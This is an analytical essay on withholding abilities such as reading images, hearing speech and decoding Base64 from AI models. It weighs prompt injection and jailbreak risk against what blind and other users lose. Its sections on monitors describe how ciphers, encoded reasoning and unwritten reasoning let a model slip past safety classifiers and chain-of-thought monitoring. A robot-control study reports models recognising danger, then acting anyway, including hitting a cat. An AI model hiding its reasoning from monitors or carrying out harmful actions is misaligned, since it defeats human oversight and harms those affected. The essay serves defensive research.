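Reading text in images is more like knowing a fact than solving a cipher. The shape of the letter R is a convention, and a model that has only seen pictures without writing can't deduce it. The same is true of speech, since a model can't work out the sound wave of a spoken word from its written form.

Leaving reading out of the training data may not fully prevent it when the encoder passes on a lot of detail. A language model's training text probably includes descriptions of letters, such as an A being two sloping lines with a bar between them. If the encoder captures lines and angles accurately, the model might identify a few large, clean letters one at a time. That could be enough to read a short command on a sign, though not a contract.

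Later training is a bigger risk. CLIP gets its abilities from one set of captioned images, which a developer can filter once. An assistant goes through several more stages of training, and its developer usually wants it to handle screenshots, charts and scanned pages. Training on any of these images would teach it to read, so the developer would have to filter images at every stage. Filtering only the later stages, as Moonshot did, would not remove what the model had already learned.

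Teaching a model to read text in images or understand speech also takes little effort, because a program can turn any text into pictures or synthetic speech, with a correct transcript for each example. Anyone with a model's weights could also attach a public encoder, so filtering makes these abilities only slightly harder to restore in open-weight models.

Filtering could be quite durable for a hosted model, because users cannot train the model and it is unlikely to gain the skill by reasoning alone. The share of protection that lasts, *s* in the earlier inequality, might be close to 1 for reading or hearing. It would be much lower for Base64, where a user only has to explain the rule or wait for a model that can work it out. An assistant that can run programs is an exception, since it could pass a picture or recording to ordinary text-recognition or transcription software and receive the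 words as text. Its developer would have to prevent it from using or installing that software.

Filtering could work for sound much as it did for CLIP. A company that wants a model that detects wear in factory machines from their sound could use a speech detector to remove every training recording that contains a voice, as Cao and colleagues removed images containing text. The model might still detect that someone was talking near the machine, but it could not have learned what the words meant. If the company built the system on a general audio encoder instead, the system could probably recognise speech.

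## Monitors that cannot read what they check

A monitor is a model or program that checks another model's inputs, outputs or reasoning. If it never learned Base64, it can't catch a harmful request written in Base64, although the same gap in the model it checks would stop that model from following the request. The sixth premise, that the absence of an ability does not weaken the defenders, therefore depends on whether the monitor or the model it checks lacks the ability.

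Wei and colleagues used this example to argue that filters, too, need safety-capability parity with the model they protect. If a developer in 2023 had put a small, cheap filter in front of GPT-4, and the filter couldn't decode Base64, it would have let through both a harmful request and a harmful answer in that form. Wei and colleagues thought people checking answers by hand would have the same trouble without help, and they expected the mismatch to grow as models learned subtler ways to disguise text.

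### Raising one model or lowering the other

Let *A* be the set of codes that a model can use and *B* the set that its monitor can read. An attacker who wants to get past the monitor needs a code in the gap between them,

*A* \ *B* = the codes in *A* that are not in *B*.

The developer can close the gap by adding codes to *B*, so that the monitor can read more, or by removing codes from *A*, so that the model can read less. Removing codes from *B* can widen the gap but cannot narrow it. The table shows what happens to a harmful request in Base64.

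| Model reads Base64 | Monitor reads Base64 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The monitor can judge the request |
| Yes | No | The request reaches the model unchecked |
| No | Yes | The model can't follow the request, and the monitor can report the attempt |
| No | No | The model can't follow the request, and nobody learns of the attempt |

Once a model has lost a perceptual or decoding ability, removing that ability from its monitor as well has no benefit. It can also do harm, because a model can copy a string it doesn't understand. An assistant might paste an encoded command into an email without its monitor recognizing the command, and another company's assistant could then decode and obey it.

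### What two monitors missed

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in two small open-weight monitors, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and disguised each in 19 ways. Neither monitor blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful requests in any genuine cipher. The most likely reason is that they couldn't read the ciphers, since their underlying language models completely failed to decode 12 and 14 of the 19 disguises, respectively. A monitor could block text it can't read, but these two let it through.

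Small monitors can also differ in ways that are hard to predict. When the 100 harmful requests were written in full-width letters, a wide form of the alphabet used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters, Llama Guard blocked 85 of them and WildGuard blocked none.

A monitor that can read a request may still fail to flag it. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using a monitor's activations on plain text, then applied it to disguised requests that it had not seen in any form. When invisible characters were mixed into the text, the classifier found harmful content in about 8 of every 100 harmful requests that Llama Guard had nevertheless labelled safe. The figure for WildGuard was about 7. More safety training might fix these cases, but it would do little to help with a cipher that the monitor can't decode.

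The study also shows that developers who test a monitor can easily overestimate what it can read. The model underlying Llama Guard couldn't decode a Caesar cipher at all, yet Llama Guard at first seemed to recognise the harm in 77 of 100 requests written in that cipher, while blocking none of them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their classifier had picked up surface features of the text.

The simplest repair for Base64 is to attach an ordinary decoding program to the monitor. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system, DecipherGuard, that fixed much of the problem by decoding each request before classifying it. Decoding works less well for a code that an attacker has just invented.

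### Training monitors on disguised text

Anthropic has tried a broader approach, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not discuss. A language model writes example requests and answers for each rule. The developers then expand the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and applying known jailbreak techniques, and train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

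The first classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a private code, so the monitor doesn't have to decode everything that might follow.

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on thousands of jailbreak attempts that used techniques and disguises absent from the training examples. The protected model blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Refusals rose more on harmless chemistry questions because the classifiers screened for content about chemical weapons. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people seeking prize money, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too many requests for practical use.

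The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded by about 94%, from 86% to 5%. A milder measure that works this well leaves withholding very little harm to prevent. However, the figure covers only one subject and a fixed set of attacks, and the reduction would probably be smaller against an attacker who keeps adapting.

These results also suggest that a monitor doesn't have to match every ability of the model it protects. Anthropic built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected. A monitor has to recognise what the user is asking for, which is easier than answering the request. But when Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones caught more attacks, and the larger ones that checked requests also handled unfamiliar disguises better. Training on more kinds of disguise generally helped too.

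### Using the model's own understanding

Attackers found that they could evade the first system by scattering a request across a long, innocent-looking text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation before it. They then looked for ways to get the same protection with less compute.

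The table compares the systems, with computing cost given relative to the first system's. A serious breach is an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
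| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The evidence that cost fell is much stronger than the evidence that breaches did. The last system had one breach in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, there would have been between three and four, so the difference may be partly luck. The systems also protected different models.

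Most of the final saving comes from the probe, a very simple classifier that takes the protected model's own activations as its input. At each token it computes

*p* = *σ*(*w*·*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and *σ* converts the result into a probability of harm. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues give, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate model about 8 billion. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

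Another advantage of a probe is that it doesn't have to decode encoded text itself. If the model decodes a request, its activations should contain some trace of the meaning, which the probe can use. In principle, the probe therefore keeps working as the model learns to decode new encodings. It could still miss a meaning that the model represents in an unfamiliar way.

A separate filter can't offer the same assurance. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter much faster than the model itself can catch every harmful request. Filters can still be useful, because attackers may not often find the requests they miss.

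An attacker who uses disguise to get past the monitor may also make the model much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions with four options each. It got 74.2% right normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer.

### Reasoning in a cipher

A monitor may also need to read the watched model's reasoning, because what a reasoning model writes before it answers can reveal that it is about to do something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier model to review another's actions and reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning is imperfect but promising, and may be fragile. It recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect this monitoring.

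A monitor could not check a model's reasoning if the model reasoned in a cipher the monitor did not know. The model might do this to hide something, or because an attacker told it to. This risk gives developers a reason to withhold cipher skills from the monitored model, and that reason has little to do with harmful requests from users.

In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) prompted and fine-tuned up to 10 models to solve mathematics problems while reasoning in each of 28 ciphers. A model's accuracy on the problems could drop sharply even when it translated the same cipher into English accurately. Frontier models reasoned well in familiar ciphers such as ROT13 but struggled with obscure ones.

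Translation and reasoning probably differ because a translator only has to recover words that are already there. A model reasoning in a cipher has to write each step in it and build on that step, so an early mistake can ruin every step after it.

Guo and colleagues found that models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in pretraining data, and that extra fine-tuning examples improved the skill only slowly. They see these findings as guidance for limiting the skill in future models. If cipher reasoning comes mainly from pretraining, a developer could limit it by filtering that data, and a modest amount of later training would not quickly restore it. But the link with pretraining is only a correlation. Common ciphers may also be simpler, which would make them easier to reason in regardless of the data.

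Even so, filtering looks more promising here than it did against jailbreaks. A user can explain a cipher in a sentence or two, which may be enough for a model to decode one request but not to reason fluently in the cipher. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) asked several open-weight models to reason in ROT13 about the capital of Hawaii. None could, even when the prompt listed which letter stood for which, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small closed model, could. Models of the same period therefore differed widely in this skill, and a monitor might well lack fluency in a cipher that the watched model can reason in.

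Such filtering would not necessarily stop a model from decoding a harmful request, because Guo and colleagues' models could often translate ciphers that they reasoned badly in. A developer who wanted to prevent both problems would have to remove much more.

### Other ways to hide or expose reasoning

Fang and Marks also tested whether a developer could improve the monitor instead. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter open model on about 85,500 examples until it reasoned in ROT13 and answered in ordinary English. The training took about 25 hours on five GPUs, so a skill that develops slowly can still take little computing time to teach when the cipher is common.

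They then tried to recover the reasoning without using any knowledge of the cipher. They used the logit lens, which treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last one, to see which word the model would produce at that point. In the later middle layers, the most likely word was often the English word that the model was about to write in ROT13. A second, smaller model turned these fragments into readable paragraphs that captured much of the original reasoning.

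The model apparently still reasoned in something close to English and encoded the words only near the end. Fang and Marks acknowledge that a model that developed its own code during reinforcement learning might not do this. Their fine-tuning changed the model only slightly and used reasoning that had started out in English, so the code may have been unusually easy to recover.

A model denied ciphers can still hide its reasoning by not writing it down. AISI tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

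A model that knows no ciphers can still keep a harmful plan out of its written reasoning if the plan needs little working, which is a form of rerouting. Withholding ciphers can therefore help only with tasks too long for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, and that limit seems to be rising quickly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

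### Which model should go without

If developers withhold a decoding ability, they should withhold it from the watched model but not from the monitor (asymmetric withholding). The reverse can easily happen by accident, because developers prefer small monitors for their low cost, and small models tend to be worse at decoding.

The arrangement is simple when the two models come from separate pretraining runs, since the developer can filter the data for one and not the other. It is harder when both come from the same base model, because filtering that model's data would remove the ability from both. In Anthropic's prototype, for example, the classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected.

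A developer in that position could leave the training data unfiltered and apply unlearning only to the assistant. The monitor would keep its full ability, but the assistant might regain what it had lost in its next round of training. It is probably better to filter the shared base model's training data and then teach the monitor to decode. This should be easy, since the monitor only has to translate the code, not reason in it. The assistant never receives this extra training, so it has no hidden skill to recover.

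For Base64, even that may be unnecessary, because a program attached to the monitor decodes it exactly. The same approach works for perception, as with OpenAI's separate tool for reading text in images.

A probe reads a model's activations, so it depends on what that model understands. If an assistant can't decode Base64, a probe on it can't recognise a harmful message in Base64 either. This matters little if the assistant is the message's only possible target, but a developer worried about messages passing between systems would also need a separate monitor.

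Asymmetric withholding doesn't work for codes that a user explains during the conversation, so in those cases the developer has to rely on a monitor that sees the same explanation. Making the monitor more capable also has the advantage that the developer can revise it after release. Sharma and colleagues can add a rule and retrain their classifiers, whereas changing what a base model learned in pretraining usually means training a new one.

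Withholding could still help the monitor when the assistant can run programs. An assistant that can't decode Base64 unaided may write a short program to do it, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with invisible characters. The program and the decoded message then appear in the record of the assistant's actions, where even a monitor with no decoding skill can read them.

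## What users lose, and when the loss is worth it

An assistant that cannot read text in pictures will not obey a command written on a street sign, but it also cannot tell a blind person which pills are in a bottle. The seventh premise holds only if the gain in safety exceeds losses like this one. Companies publish some figures on how people use their models, but these count pictures, voice messages and programming questions rather than uses of individual skills, so estimating the loss requires some inference.

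### Labels, letters and screens

The best figures are about blind people. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 people in 2025, most of them disabled. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) report in *Innovation for Access* that 79% of the blind and low-vision participants used AI to turn pictures into words. Of these users, 93% used it to read text, the most common use, and 51% used it at least once a day. Sighted users also used it mainly for reading, but only 9% of them used it daily.

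*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people using an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. In 68% of the 551 diary entries, the person asked further questions after the assistant's first description, often to get the exact wording of a label. Participants used it to identify medicines, confirm doses and check food for allergens. However, 34.6% of its follow-up answers about text and graphics contained an error, such as confusing 100 mg with 200 mg.

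Errors like these make the ability less valuable, and they also make partial removal risky. In the survey, 21% of blind and low-vision users said that a mistake in an AI description had hurt them. One asked how to use a cream and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. A wrong number of milligrams would be harder to notice. The altered CLIP models lost only part of their ability to recognise words, and an assistant with the same partial loss might misread labels instead of reporting that it can't read them. This could be worse than having no reader at all for someone who can't check the answer.

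The loss also depends on what people would use instead. Be My Eyes (2026), whose app connects blind people with sighted helpers by video, has 1 million blind and low-vision users and 10 million volunteers. A volunteer can easily read out a label, but a bank statement is more private. For sensitive documents, 60% of the survey's users would choose an AI tool over a human reader if the tool neither saved nor shared the picture, but only 17% of disabled users would if it sent the picture to a technology company. A small text reader that runs on the phone might therefore suit many of them better than a large hosted assistant, and a developer could provide one even if the assistant couldn't read.

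The general public often gives AI models pictures. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT's most popular features* (2025) lists image uploads first among ChatGPT's most-used features. By August 2026, multimedia accounted for 7.8% of messages, including requests to make pictures, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). More than one in six American searches in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, use voice or images, according to the company's *AI Mode U.S. Insights*. Mohan (2026), in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S*, gives the same figure without limiting it to AI Mode. None of these sources reports how many pictures contained words the user needed, as a photo of a menu usually does.

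Agents that operate a computer from screenshots depend on reading even more. They have to find the right button, understand an error message and notice that a form has rejected a date. An agent that could not read would be almost useless for this, unless the software passed it the text of each page separately.

### Warnings that a machine cannot read

Some text is meant to prevent accidents. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the signs that a description of a traffic scene should cover, including speed limits, school zones, slippery roads and directions to hospitals. A system can recognise many of these by shape or symbol, but it has to read a notice that a particular ramp closes at night.

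Missed signs are dangerous, and they also cost the company money. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after some of them drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company issued another recall over closed lanes and manually controlled junctions, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Neither article attributes the problems to an inability to read, and the software may have detected the signs but failed to act on them.

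Robots controlled by language models have that second problem. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models control of a simulated robot arm in 91 household scenes where following the instruction would cause harm. When the researchers asked whether the instruction was risky, ten of the twelve recognised the risk in more than 87% of cases. When the models controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra judged it risky to close a microwave door near a cat, then closed the door and hit the cat.

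In tests by Chang and colleagues, the models did the most harm when the instruction sounded ordinary and only the picture showed the danger. In the poisoning scenes, which included putting medicine within a child's reach, the models brought about the dangerous outcome in 61.1% of episodes. The tests didn't include written warnings, but a robot that disregards a cat may well disregard a label. Taking away a robot's ability to read might therefore reduce safety less now than one would expect. In a real kitchen, though, the label is often the only way to tell a medicine from a vitamin, so the loss would grow as robots got better at acting on what they perceive.

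### Base64, malware and Napoleon's letter

Few people type Base64, but computers use it constantly. Email programs convert attachments into it because email began as a system for plain text. Web pages use it to embed small images, and programmers find it in settings files and login tokens. People who write malware use it to disguise commands, so security analysts have to decode it.

Nobody seems to publish figures on how often people ask an assistant to decode something. The closest figure is for programming, which Gizmodo put at 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025. That understates technical work in general, because OpenAI's usage data leave out business accounts and its coding product, Codex (*Signals individual data*, OpenAI, 2026).

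Losing an assistant's ability to decode Base64 probably matters little for any single string, since a free program decodes it instantly and without mistakes. An analyst with one suspicious email would lose a minute by switching to that program. The loss is larger when an analyst has thousands of emails to sort, or doesn't realise that a string is encoded, because an assistant that can't decode it may not mention the attack. The analyst would also gain some protection, since a decoded email may contain commands aimed at the assistant.

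A simple program can't decipher a code that nobody has the key to. An engineer named Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. The letter was two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, and Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, confirmed the solution and said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

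These solutions drew on several abilities at once. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that Church gave the model a blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, and that it transcribed the marks and broke the code. OpenAI and Anthropic models also helped to read two messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, by doing research and reproducing the machine's workings, according to Begeek's *Enigma : l'IA fait tomber deux messages historiques* (2026). To prevent such work, a developer would have to weaken a model's programming and general reasoning. Removing only the ability to decode Base64 would leave nearly all of it possible.

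Historians lose less if they can use a specialised system instead. An AI trained on the medieval archives of Notre-Dame in Paris transcribes 14,600 pages of abbreviated Latin, recognising 88% to 94% of the characters. The historian in charge told AFP that the work would take several decades by hand. The system can do this without an email account, so its attack surface is much smaller than a general assistant's.

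### Captions and hands-free use

A developer could leave an assistant unable to understand speech without taking away ordinary captions or dictation, because both need only a transcriber. In Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, 54% of the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants who used AI captions used them at least once a day, though this figure is rough because the group had only 54 members. They used captions mostly for recorded videos and online meetings. Dictation is sixth on OpenAI's list of popular features.

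One participant asked for captions that convey background sounds and emotions as well as words, which requires a system that analyses the sound itself. Hands-free use also requires a system that responds to spoken commands. *VisionAssist* (Çalışkan and Sanchez-Riera, 2026) describes an app that lets people with low vision find objects, hear descriptions and make emergency calls by voice. The paper gives no figures on the app's use. Emergency calls are presumably rare, but a person who has fallen and can't reach the screen would have no substitute for calling by voice.

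### Who pays and who is protected

Averages can hide how unevenly the loss falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use an ability 5,000 times per million requests. In 4,900 of those uses, it saves a sighted person some typing, worth 1 unit each time. In the other 100, it is a blind person's only private way to read a letter, worth 100 units each time. Withholding the ability would lose 14,900 units of value, two thirds of it from 2% of the uses. A developer who looked only at how often people used the ability would miss most of that loss.

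Withholding an ability sometimes protects the same users who lose it. Prompt injection mostly harms the assistant's own user, so the developer can reasonably turn the ability off by default and let users who need it turn it back on and accept the risk. This works less well when an attack on one user's assistant would expose a colleague's files. Jailbreaks mostly harm other people, and a setting that lets any user restore the ability would not protect them, because the person attempting the jailbreak could use it too.

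### Withholding alone

A developer that withholds an ability while its rivals keep it may lose customers and prevent little harm. Developers have made different choices about faces, so some models have named people in photographs when others would not. Someone trying to jailbreak one model can switch to a more permissive one. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro had this limitation, because people could already download a DeepSeek model that was slightly better at hacking.

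Attackers who use prompt injection have to target whichever assistant their victims use. Suppose 30% of an assistant's users leave for one that can still read text in images. They are exposed to attacks again, so the restriction prevents about 30% fewer attacks, but they also regain the ability, so the total loss to users falls by about 30% as well. If the users who leave are typical, a restriction that did more good than harm still does. But the developer has lost 30% of its customers, and may reject a restriction that would benefit the public.

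A common standard or a law would remove the competitive disadvantage of withholding an ability, since every developer would have to withhold it. But it would also leave a blind user with no other assistant to switch to. Competition is a weaker obstacle for specialised products, because a hospital that buys a skin-lesion classifier doesn't need it to read text.

### A rule and two worked examples

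A developer can compare the two sides for one ability in one product. It should withhold the ability if

*a* × *s* × (1 − *m*) × *h* > *u* × *v*.

On the left, *a* is the number of attacks through the ability per million requests, *s* is the share that succeed, *m* is the share of successful attacks that would also have succeeded by another route, and *h* is the average harm per successful attack. On the right, *u* is the number of legitimate uses per million requests and *v* is the average value lost per use. In the earlier inequality, *s* was the share of protection that lasts, and *r* had the role that *m* has here.

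Take a general assistant that reads text in images, with the invented values *a* = 20, *s* = 0.1, *m* = 0.9 and *u* = 5,000. Two attacks succeed per million requests. Withholding the ability prevents one tenth of them, which is 0.2, and costs 5,000 legitimate uses. The harm of an average attack must therefore exceed

5,000 / 0.2 = 25,000

times the value of an average use. If a use is worth 10 cents, the attack has to do more than $2,500 of damage. Adding a joke about onions to a summary does not, but paying a false invoice might.

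The result depends heavily on rerouting, as the table shows with the other values unchanged.

| Share that would reroute (*m*) | Attacks prevented per million requests | *h* must exceed *v* by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 12,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 25,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 250,000 |

The invented *u* is probably too low for reading text in images. If 7.8% of messages (78,000 per million) involve multimedia, and even if only a quarter of those require reading, *u* is 19,500 and the factor rises to 97,500. The invented value is probably too high for Base64. Programming accounts for 4.2% of messages (42,000 per million), and if one in a hundred of those contains encoded text, *u* is 420 and the factor falls to 2,100. Each use of Base64 decoding is also less valuable to users because free decoders exist. The case for withholding it therefore depends more on whether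 doing so stops enough attackers than on what users lose.

Other defences affect both *s* and *m*, so a developer has to estimate both with those defences in place. Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The same proportional cut in the first example would lower *s* from 0.1 to about 0.005 and raise the factor from 25,000 to about 489,000. But defences that also block the other routes leave attackers fewer alternatives, which lowers *m* and makes withholding more effective.

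Users of the skin-lesion classifier have almost no reason to want it to read. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone plants a misleading word in one photo per million, that the word changes the diagnosis 20% of the time, and that half of the successful attackers could have succeeded by altering the photo in some other way. Suppose also that two photos per million carry a label that would help the classifier. Per million photos, withholding then prevents 0.1 successful attacks and loses two uses, so it is worthwhile if *h* is more than 20 times *v*. The harm of a missed melanoma is surely that large. Attacks are 20 times rarer than in the first example, yet the required ratio of *h* to *v* is 1,250 times smaller. If *u* were zero, withholding would be worthwhile if it prevented any harm at all.

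This assumes that removing the ability does no other damage. If accuracy on ordinary photos fell by 0.1 percentage points, there would be 1,000 extra wrong diagnoses per million, far more than the 0.1 attacks prevented. The altered classifier was slightly more accurate than the original on untouched melanoma photos, but a hospital would probably need tens of thousands of test photos to rule out a 0.1-point drop. The hospital should also compare removing the ability with blurring the text.

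### Withholding from some and not others

A developer can withhold the ability in some sessions and keep it in others. For example, 1% of the general assistant's requests might come from sessions in which it can make payments without asking. Because those sessions are attractive targets, they might receive 10 of the 20 attacks, but only 20 of the 5,000 legitimate readings. With *s* and *m* as before, withholding the ability only there prevents 0.1 attacks and blocks 20 legitimate uses, so *h* must exceed *v* by a factor of 200 instead of 25,000. The average harm is also likely to be higher where money is involved. The case is weaker if attackers can put the same command in ordinary text, and with *m* at 0.99 the factor is 2,000.

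To withhold an ability from only some users, a developer needs either a model that still has the ability or a second model. The developer can block pictures in some sessions and allow them in others, but filtering an ability out of a model's training data affects every customer who uses that model. Running two versions adds cost, and the developer has to make sure that a blocked session can't send a picture to an unblocked one to be read.

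If developers grant access by customer, they must decide who qualifies. Security analysts could get access through their employers. Blind users would have to prove a disability to read their own post, and most disabled participants in Hanuschock and Silverman's survey considered privacy at least as important as the efficiency and independence that AI gave them. Their report recommends that developers not censor descriptions or captions without the user's consent. Someone could also falsely claim to be blind or borrow a blind person's account.

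Letting the model decide case by case what to withhold can give inconsistent results. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the assistant refused to read some participants the names and addresses on their letters, but for others it read out full names from medical labels and even salaries. A fixed rule, such as blocking pictures whenever the assistant can send money, is cruder, but users can learn what to expect.

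### Rare disasters and unknown rerouting

The rule uses the average harm of an attack, and a very rare disaster can dominate that average. Suppose a typical attack does 100 units of harm, but a fraction *p* of attacks do 10 billion. The average is then about

*h* = 100 + *p* × 10,000,000,000.

With *v* at 1 unit and the break-even factor at 25,000, a developer should keep the ability if *p* is one in a million, which makes *h* 10,100, and withhold it if *p* is one in 100,000, which makes *h* 100,100. Ordinary testing could not distinguish these two values of *p*, because measuring it would take far more than 100,000 successful attacks.

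It would be a mistake to conclude that a small chance of disaster always justifies withholding. The people most likely to cause a disaster are probably also the most persistent, so they are more likely to find another route. Suppose that 99 of every 100 successful attacks do 1 unit of harm each and have a 90% chance of succeeding by another route, while the last does 10,000 units and has a 99.9% chance. Multiplying the average of (1 − *m*) by the average of *h* suggests that withholding prevents about 10 units of harm per attack. Working out each kind separately gives

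(99 × 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 × 10,000) / 100 ≈ 0.2,

which is about 50 times less. A developer should therefore apply the rule to casual and determined attackers separately, and ask in particular whether the worst attacks have any other way in.

For most products, nobody knows *m* even roughly. The 2023 results for Base64 suggest 0.7 to 0.8 or higher, but they come from jailbreaks on models that are now obsolete. A developer could measure *m* by blocking one kind of input on a random sample of accounts for a few weeks and counting how many attackers succeed in other ways. The developer could exempt people who depend on the ability and, because blocking is easy to reverse, restore it for everyone else if most attackers got through anyway.
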